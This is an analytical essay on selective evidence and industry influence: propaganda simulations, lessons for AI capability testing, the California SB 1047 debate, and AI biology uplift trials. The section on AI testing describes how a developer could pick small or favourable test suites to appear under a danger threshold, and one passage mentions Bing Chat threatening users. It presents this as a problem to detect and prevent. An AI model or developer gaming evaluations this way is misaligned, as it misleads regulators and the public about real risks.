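A policy maker who starts with 25% credence in the truth, the average in the model, has odds of 1 to 3. An honest result of 6 successes in 10 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which raises the credence to 33%. Then the propagandist sends five studies, each with 4 successes in 10, the mildest result that counts against the truth. Each study multiplies the odds by about 0.67. After all six studies, the odds are about 1 to 15, a credence of about 6%.

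Five such studies are easy to find, because if 20 scientists each test B ten times, about five of them will get a result that favours A. The 20 studies together would typically contain 110 successes in 200 trials, and a policy maker who saw them all would raise their estimate from 25% to about 95%. The policy maker who ended up at 6% did the arithmetic correctly, but the studies they saw, though real, were unrepresentative.

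### When selective sharing works

Weatherall and colleagues compare the process to a tug of war. On average, the scientists' results pull policy makers towards the truth and the propagandist's selection pulls them away from it. If the contest goes on long enough, the stronger side wins.

In a ring of 20 scientists running ten-trial studies, with B succeeding 55% of the time, policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist. With a propagandist, they became convinced of the worse option while the scientists were reaching the right answer. Hearing from more scientists reduced this effect. The formula above roughly estimates how many they would need to hear from, if all 20 scientists are testing B and the propagandist passes on every misleading study.

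| Trials per study | Studies pointing the wrong way | Scientists (of 20) a policy maker must hear for the truth to win on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1 |

Increasing each study from ten trials to a hundred only halves the share of misleading studies, but it helps policy makers far more than that because the honest studies also become much more convincing. In the simulations too, with ten scientists in a complete network, policy makers listening to 90% of them and B succeeding 55% of the time, the propagandist had almost no influence once studies were large enough. Larger studies have more statistical power, meaning a greater chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. A bigger difference between the options has a similar effect. When Weatherall and colleagues raised B's success rate in simulations with 20 scientists in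 a ring, ten trials per study and policy makers hearing from half the scientists, the policy makers tended to get the answer right despite the propaganda.

According to the paper's appendix, misleading results become rarer in large studies, but those that occur carry more weight. Among very small studies, misleading results can become more common as size increases. Only about 20% of two-trial studies point the wrong way, a smaller share than for ten-trial studies, because half of the two-trial studies end in a tie. When B was better by only about a tenth of a percentage point, misleading results became more common with size across the whole range that Weatherall and colleagues examined. How large a study must be before misleading results become rarer therefore depends on the size of the effect.

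Adding scientists often made things worse. If policy makers still listen to the same number of people, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Policy makers did better when fewer scientists each ran more trials. When the community could run 100 trials per round in total, for example, two scientists running 50 each was better than ten running ten each.

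Whether a slow scientific consensus helps policy makers depends on whether the propagandist is winning. With B at 70% and 20 trials per study, the evidence was clear, and the slower ring network gave policy makers more time to learn the truth. With B at 55% and five trials per study, the propagandist was winning, and policy makers did better with the complete network, where the scientists agreed sooner. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose model Weatherall and colleagues adapted, had found that slow agreement often helps scientists because it stops them from settling too early on a wrong theory. The network comparison complicates his finding, since the same delay can hurt the public when someone exploits it.

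### Running studies and hiding some of them

In a second version of the model, the propagandist uses a strategy called biased production, running studies with the same methods as everyone else but publishing only those that favour A. With ten scientists running ten trials each, B at 55% and policy makers listening to half of the scientists, policy makers were less likely to believe the truth the more studies the propagandist could afford.

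The propagandist did best by splitting the research into the smallest possible studies. Someone with 1,000 trials could run them as 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed, making it look as if B never worked. A single thousand-trial study would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues confirmed the pattern for a propagandist who had 50 trials and faced ten honest scientists, even though policy makers heard from all ten. The propagandist misled policy makers by running many small studies, but not by running a few larger ones.

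Adding honest scientists always helps against biased production, because the propagandist does not use their results in that strategy. Selective sharing can still be the better strategy for a company, especially when the field is large and the question is hard. Other people pay for the studies, and nobody can dismiss them as industry research.

A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial topics. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source and reported one result for each side every round. They compared this with reporting two random results and with reporting everything. The simulations used complete networks of 6, 10 or 20 scientists, with B at 55%, 60% or 70% and 5, 10 or 20 trials per study. Reporting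 one result for each side never worked better than either alternative and often made learning much slower. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the results that favour the better option are on average a little stronger. With ten trials and B at 55%, a balanced pair of studies provides about a quarter as much evidence as two studies picked at random.

### Stubborn researchers and selective funders

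So far the propagandist has influenced only policy makers, but scientists can be misled too. *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds a permanently biased researcher to a model community of honest ones. This researcher's experiments favour the worse option more often than they should, and no evidence changes that. As a result, the community never converges on the truth. One remedy the paper explores is letting scientists choose whom to trust. Weatherall and colleagues note that large studies help here for a different reason: they make it easier to see that one person's results are improbably far from everyone else's.

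Bias can also arise without any person being biased. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors prescribed widely on the theory that suppressing them would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

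Researchers had disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard counted deaths, which was expensive and took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the heartbeat studies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. Morganroth, who held the same views before and after receiving industry money, published a great deal and became influential. The companies influenced the field by choosing whose work to fund, without having to change anyone's mind.

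Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. In their simulation, 20 researchers compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Their methods vary, so the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others. Each researcher runs 50 to 100 trials, and a company pays for 20 or 100 more by anyone whose method favors the drug by more than three percentage points. Researchers occasionally leave, and their replacements usually learn the method of a productive colleague. The more money the company gave, the less likely the community was to conclude that the drug was worse than no treatment. When everyone used the same method, the money had no such effect, because the company had no differences in method to select for.

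Public funding made the bias worse when an agency funded the most productive researchers, because some of them were productive thanks to the company. The agency did better when it judged productivity without counting industry-funded trials.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows each researcher's bias in advance, which no real company could. In their version, which has 100 scientists, the company must learn from the results it pays for. Over 400 rounds, the company could still push the community towards the wrong answer, and did so more easily when methods were more diverse. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder. They think allocating funding by lottery among proposals of adequate quality is worth exploring, but want more modelling before anyone commits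 to it.

### How far to trust the model

Weatherall and colleagues say their model gives "how-potentially" information, meaning that it is realistic enough to explore processes that could occur in the actual world. Many philosophers hold instead that simple simulations show only how something could possibly happen. Historians have documented that cigarette companies selected evidence, and the model shows that this kind of selection can mislead even careful reasoners. Weatherall and colleagues conclude from both that the strategy was probably an important cause of the delay in regulating tobacco.

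The simulations show that selective evidence can mislead people without fraud or stupidity, which is easy to doubt before doing the arithmetic. But nobody fitted the numbers to the tobacco case, so we cannot use them to estimate how many years of delay the campaign caused, or how much it mattered compared with addiction and tax revenue.

In the basic model, a policy maker can count the same study twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without this double counting, the propagandist was less effective, particularly against policy makers who heard from many scientists, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

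A bigger problem is that the policy makers never ask why someone is sending them these studies. Suppose that a policy maker knows that scientists ran 20 ten-trial studies and that the propagandist passes on every one that favours A. If B were worse, the policy maker should expect about ten studies, so receiving only five is evidence *for* B. That count alone would raise a 25% credence that B is better to about 83%. Weatherall and colleagues mention allowing for selection as a possible defence but leave the details to future work. This defence works only if the policy maker knows roughly how many studies there were, and a company that runs its own studies can keep that number secret.

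Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, criticised modelling science as a choice between two options as too simple. In Schöppl's model, 30 agents exchange arguments based on nine connected pieces of evidence, and a quarter of the agents share only misleading ones. This roughly doubled the community's average error between steps 10 and 50 of the simulation, and the error was still above normal at step 100, the last step observed. Schöppl expects the community to approach the right answer in the long run, because there are only nine facts to discover and even the misleading agents help to reveal them. Selective evidence therefore also does harm in a quite different model, but whether the harm is permanent probably depends on whether new misleading results keep appearing.

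Disagreement can also persist without a propagandist. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated two groups comparing an old theory of combustion with the modern one. One group mostly saw how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and the other saw how its mass changed. The groups ended up favouring opposite theories even though they exchanged predictions, and agreed only once they also shared how strongly they supported each theory. Finding two camps looking at different evidence therefore doesn't show that anybody arranged it.

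Some evidence from real research fits these models. Reviews of clinical studies, summarised by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, find that industry-funded studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, though their methods are at least as good by the usual checks. Fraud therefore seems an unlikely explanation. Selection is a better one, but so are subtler design choices, such as comparing a drug with too low a dose of its rival.

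### What this implies for testing AI

None of these simulations concerns dangerous capabilities, so any lesson for AI is an inference. If "B is better" stands for "this model makes people better at a dangerous task", a company that wanted to avoid a capability threshold would be in the propagandist's position and would benefit from small studies that happen to find no effect. The same mathematics applies to a company or campaign group that passes on only the alarming results.

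The supply of test results is also closer to the unlimited supply in Weatherall and colleagues' model than to Schöppl's nine facts. A developer can rerun many automated tests with new prompts or questions for little more than the cost of computing time.

This favours a few large studies over many small ones. If a developer or government can pay for 1,000 participants, one trial of all 1,000 leaves far less room for selecting results than a hundred trials of ten. The same applies to automated tests, although repeating one question 1,000 times does not replace asking many different ones.

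Even a very large test will give a precise estimate of the model's ability that is too low if the elicitation is poor. With the heart drugs, more trials measuring heartbeats would only have made doctors more confident in the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a written quiz about viruses is cheaper than watching people work in a laboratory, but it may measure something different. It may be worth paying for two large studies with different methods, provided the developer commits to publishing both.

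Developers should also report every result, including those from tests they abandoned. Where details would help an attacker, developers could at least publish the number of tests and show the rest to an outside reviewer. A reader who knows the total can correct for much of the selection, as in the example of the 20 studies.

Finally, the developer should choose the test suite and the passing score before seeing any results. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five independent test suites has a 26% chance of wrongly suggesting it is safe. The chance that at least one does so is about 78%. A developer who can choose the suite after seeing the results can therefore usually find a reassuring one, and may sincerely believe it is the best of the five.

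*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much such choices matter. Meta's research used a lenient statistical standard to look for benefits to users' well-being, while its joint studies with academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter one. The joint studies found that people who left Facebook voted for Trump 2.6% less. This difference was not significant under the stricter standard, but it would have been under the lenient one. The stricter standard is good practice when a study tests many outcomes at once, so the problem is using different standards for benefits and harms.

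Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that technology companies can try study designs in private before they announce one. A public commitment to a test plan therefore loses much of its value if the developer has already run the test. For AI, the developer would have to commit before the first trial run, or an outsider would need to see the records of earlier runs.

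## California's SB 1047 and how much evidence regulation needs

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Many opponents had argued that there was too little evidence of the dangers to justify the law. Cigarette and oil companies used to make a similar argument, but honest people also make it when the evidence is thin, and many of those asking for more evidence in 2024 were university researchers with nothing obvious to gain.

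### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to expensive modified versions of them. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

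Before training such a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. Voluntary frameworks are often too vague for that, as SaferAI's scores later showed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

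From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published the audit with redactions. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them for violations. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

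SB 1047 attached no probability to "unreasonable risk," so courts would have had to decide how much evidence of danger was enough. The standard was neither rule-in nor rule-out. The bill did address uplift by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that only repeated a textbook would not have counted as dangerous.

### The argument for waiting

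On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. In the letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not exist yet, so developers had no reliable way to tell whether a model could cause critical harm. The version that passed three weeks later required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

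Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, then wrote to Newsom, and Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. A few days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that the bill's restrictions lacked an "evidentiary basis". They preferred to stop people from making weapons with AI through federal controls on the physical tools required. But they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting rules, which they expected to reveal more about the models' "true risks".

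Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the evidence existed. OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models, and an expert who had tested one model intensively thought such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. The largest developers had already promised, at the White House and in Seoul, to do the kind of testing the bill required. Wiener wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear.

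Wiener relied on expert opinion and the companies' own warnings, and cited no experiment showing that a model had helped anyone build a weapon, so Lofgren was right that direct evidence was scarce. But the bill was meant to prevent mass casualties, and their absence up to then was weak evidence that future models would be safe.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", a sentence that opponents of regulation have liked. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost. A small specialised model might be just as dangerous, he argued, while a large model would face strict rules even when people used it for basic tasks. More evidence of danger would not have answered this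 objection, because it was about which models the bill covered. Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a stricter demand for evidence in his essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argued that governments should leave existing rules as they are until they understand AI's "marginal risk", the new risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado thought research on this still consisted mostly of questions and hypotheticals, and he gave examples of alarms that had come to nothing. In one, many people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effects on security.

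Marginal risk is worth measuring and is close to what this field calls uplift. The bill's exception for public information rested on the same idea. But Casado wanted lawmakers to know the marginal risk before they acted, which amounts to a rule-in standard for legislation. Much of the evidence would have to come from developers, and in 2024 no California law required them to produce it. The false alarms Casado cited are a fair reason to discount the next alarm somewhat, though a weak model's harmlessness is little evidence that a stronger one will be harmless. Less than eight months after the veto, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a risk. Even that reason would not have met Casado's test, which required understanding the risk.

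"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado said at an event that Fortune (2024) covered. He said he should have been one voice in the debate over SB 1047 but had ended up driving it, and he hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

Some academics had already made a more careful version of the argument. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". That condition leaves room for lighter rules based on weaker evidence. Their list of priorities, which Stanford RegLab reproduces, includes more transparency about how companies design and develop AI. They did not specify how high the standard should be or which policies count as highly committal.

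### Rules that limit and rules that inform

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. They first argued that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive and threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it.

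Some dangers are also much easier to study than others. Developers can easily test whether a model will write an openly racist sentence, but not how using it will affect millions of people. And a record of safe operation can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and engineers had neglected the warnings partly because of those successes.

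Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to test, document and disclose. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules produce the missing knowledge.

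SB 1047 contained both kinds:

| Duty in the bill | Kind of rule | What it would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Substantive | Fewer dangerous releases, and perhaps fewer useful ones |
| Record tests so that others can repeat them | Process | Results that outsiders could check |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Process | An independent account of compliance |
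| Report incidents within 72 hours | Process | Early data on real failures |
| Let employees report dangers to the state | Process | Facts that a company preferred to keep private |

Newsom could only sign or veto the whole bill. Lofgren and Eshoo objected mainly to its restrictions, but the veto also blocked the reporting rules they liked. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that it also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

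Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. The rules include registering large models, assessing risks before release and protecting whistleblowers. By a rough count, SB 1047 had close counterparts to eight or nine of them. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had only one, a government AI safety institute.

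They argue for compulsory documents partly because companies otherwise have a reason not to write things down. They quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Historians could reconstruct what cigarette companies knew only because people there had put so much in writing. An AI company that learned from the tobacco lawsuits not to record its concerns would leave much less evidence.

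Lawyers can also draft a mandatory risk assessment that satisfies the rule without admitting anything. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a company's documents with its competitors' and count unusually thin ones against it. SB 1047 had a similar provision. Such comparisons would work poorly if every company's documents were equally vague.

They also call the downside of a simple registration rule "practically negligible", since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but annual audits and repeatable tests for dangerous capabilities cost more, and publishing the details of some tests could help an attacker. Although process rules usually burden developers less than bans do, legislators still have to weigh each rule's drawbacks against the information they would gain from it.

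### How well the tobacco comparison holds

To show how familiar the call for evidence is, Casper and colleagues printed three similar-sounding quotations with the subject removed and asked readers to guess who said each. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and colleagues to Newsom, and the third from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer arguing against action on climate change.

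The resemblance is weak evidence of motive. Suppose that 90% of stalling companies would ask for more evidence before acting on a poorly understood risk, and that 75% of honest sceptics would too. Someone who thought a speaker equally likely to be stalling or honest should raise the probability of stalling from 50% to only about 55% on hearing the request. Casper and colleagues also chose the quotations because they matched. One could make a similar quiz with quotations from people who asked for evidence of dangers that turned out not to exist, and it would be just as unfair to those who worry about AI.

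The quotations also omit context. Lofgren's earlier letter to Wiener uses nearly the same line about what "current evidence suggests" to refer to restrictions on openly released models. Lofgren supported it with a federal report from the previous month, which had recommended monitoring such models without restricting them. Casper and colleagues also join two phrases from different sentences of Newsom's veto message and leave out its warning against waiting for a catastrophe. To their credit, they caution readers against drawing conclusions from quotes out of context and call the people asking for evidence a diverse group.

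The same statement can be stalling or a fair description of the science, depending on the evidence available at the time, so a better comparison would look at how much evidence each speaker was asking people to set aside. The cancer doctor testified a year after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, which rested on dozens of population studies. In 2024, there was no similar body of evidence on whether AI models help people build weapons.

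Their charge about undisclosed interests is more specific. Five of the *Path* statement's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, but the original version listed only their university posts. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but didn't name any. They should have disclosed these ties, which could reasonably have led readers to give the statement less weight.

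Casper and colleagues make no such complaint about the remaining 12 authors. According to CalChamber (2024), the publication of a business group that opposed the bill, AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California wrote letters against it. On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". Academics who had read much the same literature disagreed, as one would expect if it did not settle the question.

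But their independence doesn't fully remove the worry, because industrial selection, as Holman and Bruner modelled it, can mislead a field even when everyone in it is sincere. Technology companies employ or fund much of the AI research community, so honest sceptics might get more money and attention than honest worriers. Casper and colleagues show that the conditions for this exist, but not that it happened in the debate over SB 1047.

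The two sides have since moved closer together, or were closer than they sounded. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that expert disagreement can prompt policymakers to speed this up. Several of them had signed the earlier statement. Cigarette companies, by contrast, did not respond to their critics by asking for laws that would make them disclose more. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and another signatory, Dawn Song, for discussions.

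### How probable a danger must be

Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence. In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that no amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain. Anyone who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

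Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Heather Douglas's work on inductive risk, beginning with a paper in 2000, explains why this is difficult. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which showed tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and regularly classifying them as healthy made dioxin look safer. Researchers who test AI models have the same problem when they must score a model's mostly correct instructions for a laboratory procedure as a success or a failure.

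The rule for deciding on safeguards also works for laws. A measure is justified once the probability of danger exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a needless measure and *M* is the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger does 19 units of harm, a measure that would do 1 unit if needless is justified once the probability exceeds 5%, because 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. A measure that would do 10 units needs a probability of about 34%. Different regulations therefore need different amounts of evidence. Someone who put the probability at 10% could consistently want companies to publish their test results and oppose a ban on releasing the model.

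This supports the distinction between process and substantive rules, but it also exposes a weakness in it. Publishing a test result prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If a disclosure rule costing 1 would avert only a tenth of the loss, *M* falls from 19 to 1.9 and the required probability rises from 5% to about 34%. That is the same probability required for a measure that costs ten times as much and averts the whole loss. The table shows how much the required probability depends on *M*.

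| Loss that the measure would avert | Probability needed if it costs 1 | Probability needed if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 34% | 84% |
| 19 | 5% | 34% |
| 190 | 0.5% | 5% |

Participants in the debate over SB 1047 disagreed about how much harm a needless law would do. Lofgren thought it could do a lot, fearing that developers would stop releasing open models, which small companies depend on. Wiener thought the law would add little burden because the largest companies had already promised to do the testing. Casado suggested that the best policy for human welfare might be to invest heavily in AI, in which case people could die because delay made medicines arrive late.

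The harm from a missed danger is no easier to agree on. It depends on how many people an attack would kill and whether the attacker could have used another model. A company deciding for itself might count lawsuits and lost customers but not most of the harm to strangers, and would then demand a higher probability of danger before adopting safeguards than the public should. The developer also knows the most about what safeguards cost and has a reason to overstate it, while a group campaigning for safeguards has a reason to overstate the possible harm.

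A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate the probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that this is true of the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a legislator cannot use the rule to decide what to do, but it can still reveal the legislator's assumptions. A legislator who accepts the costs in the middle row and votes against the cheap measure is treating the probability as below 5%, and others can ask for the reason.

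### The California Report

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also asked experts for advice on what should replace it, and named Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to lead them. According to Fortune (2024), Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and had founded World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the work with her. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, and Bommasani was one of its two main writers.

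The writers interpreted evidence broadly, although, given who they were, one might have expected another call for a high standard of evidence. They argued that medicine can often demand randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that, so policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases. They also accepted evidence about dangers that had not yet caused harm.

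Bommasani and colleagues included tobacco and energy among those historical cases. Consumer products, including tobacco, gave them lessons about public transparency and clear standards. Energy policy showed them the need for accountability when interests conflict, and the usefulness of simulations. The contrast between Exxon's forecasts and its public statements illustrates both. They concluded that governments should build on what companies know but have independent means to verify what they claim, which they call "trust but verify". They recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

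In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, and "trust but verify" doesn't answer the hardest question, which is what a government should do when verification fails or the results are ambiguous. Companies would also find these recommendations easier to accept than a ban on risky releases, so the outcome doesn't rule out the influence of interests. The report lists Li's affiliation as Stanford and omits World Labs. But the group recommended that companies disclose information they might prefer to keep private, which a strategy of doubt is unlikely to have produced.

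### Measuring industry influence

Researchers have begun to count signs of industry influence instead of arguing from examples. According to the news site The University Network, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), covering four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of 27 known patterns of "corporate capture", the process by which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. The most frequent patterns included disputed interpretations of existing law and attempts to steer the debate, typically by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The articles also described lobbying, political donations and officials who moved into jobs at AI companies.

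This is good evidence that journalists reported many such attempts, but weaker evidence of how much influence the companies had. Journalists favour stories about conflict and miss lobbying that stays private, so the true frequency could be higher or lower. The average of about two and a half instances per article is also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as a similar count for groups that campaign for regulation. Regulation does sometimes stifle innovation, so someone who says so may be repeating a company's message or describing a real effect, and counting these statements doesn't distinguish between the two.

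In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what companies and others wrote to regulators. Anyone may send comments when an American federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They were testing the theory of information capture, which holds that companies gain influence by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can.

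Tran and colleagues found little support for it. Among comments of equal length, those from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. However, when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. This comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for further study.

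They suggest that companies citing so little evidence contradict their own calls for evidence-based policy, but the study did not check whether the companies that cited little had made such calls. It also left out reports attached to comments, which could have contained evidence, and it could not determine what the cited websites contained or whether any citation changed a regulator's mind.

A count of citations would also miss selective sharing, since a propagandist may cite many real studies. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources, but a campaign group can cite court rulings, government reports and journal articles that all favour its side. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what each commenter cited with all the relevant sources it could have cited.

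## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

When Zoe Lofgren complained in August 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of weapons from advanced AI, researchers had already begun to look for such evidence with uplift trials, which compare a group given an AI model with a group that has none. It would be unethical to let novices try to build a biological weapon, so researchers use a substitute, such as writing a plan or doing laboratory work with harmless materials. People can always dispute, honestly or dishonestly, how much the substitute reveals about the real danger.

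### The missing comparison with web search

Some early warnings about AI and biology came from experiments with no control group. Such experiments cannot show whether people could have found the same dangerous information with a search engine. The essay *Propaganda or Science* checked the citations on biological risk in a paper that favoured banning powerful open models, which anyone can download. According to the essay, the best evidence was statements from Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see, and the rest depended on a single experiment without a control group. Researchers who had run one such experiment agreed that, without a comparison with Google, it did not show that current open models made an attack by non-experts much more likely, but they were still concerned about future models.

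Studies outside biology had the same problem. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examined seven studies of how people might misuse open models, for example in scams or cyberattacks, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of them. Those six studies are not necessarily wrong, as the paper notes, but on their own they could not show that open models add to existing risks.

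By the end of January 2024, two studies had made the comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and experts then scored its plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

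Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of model access from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 points would be nearly a quarter of the internet-only average. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. One of the two models also refused many requests, so the study partly measured how well its safeguards worked.

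The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could also use GPT-4, and the biologists got a version that did not refuse. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant under the stricter threshold OpenAI used to avoid false positives when comparing many outcomes. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

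OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false positive, so the usual statistical methods may not suit these tests. OpenAI disclosed all this, but a company could instead report only "not significant" and leave out the footnote.

Both studies answered the objection about web search, but neither included laboratory work, so they could not show whether a person with a better plan could carry it out. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still called for tests with clear controls and more realistic conditions. Trials also remained rare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, only Anthropic had reported one.

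### The fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4

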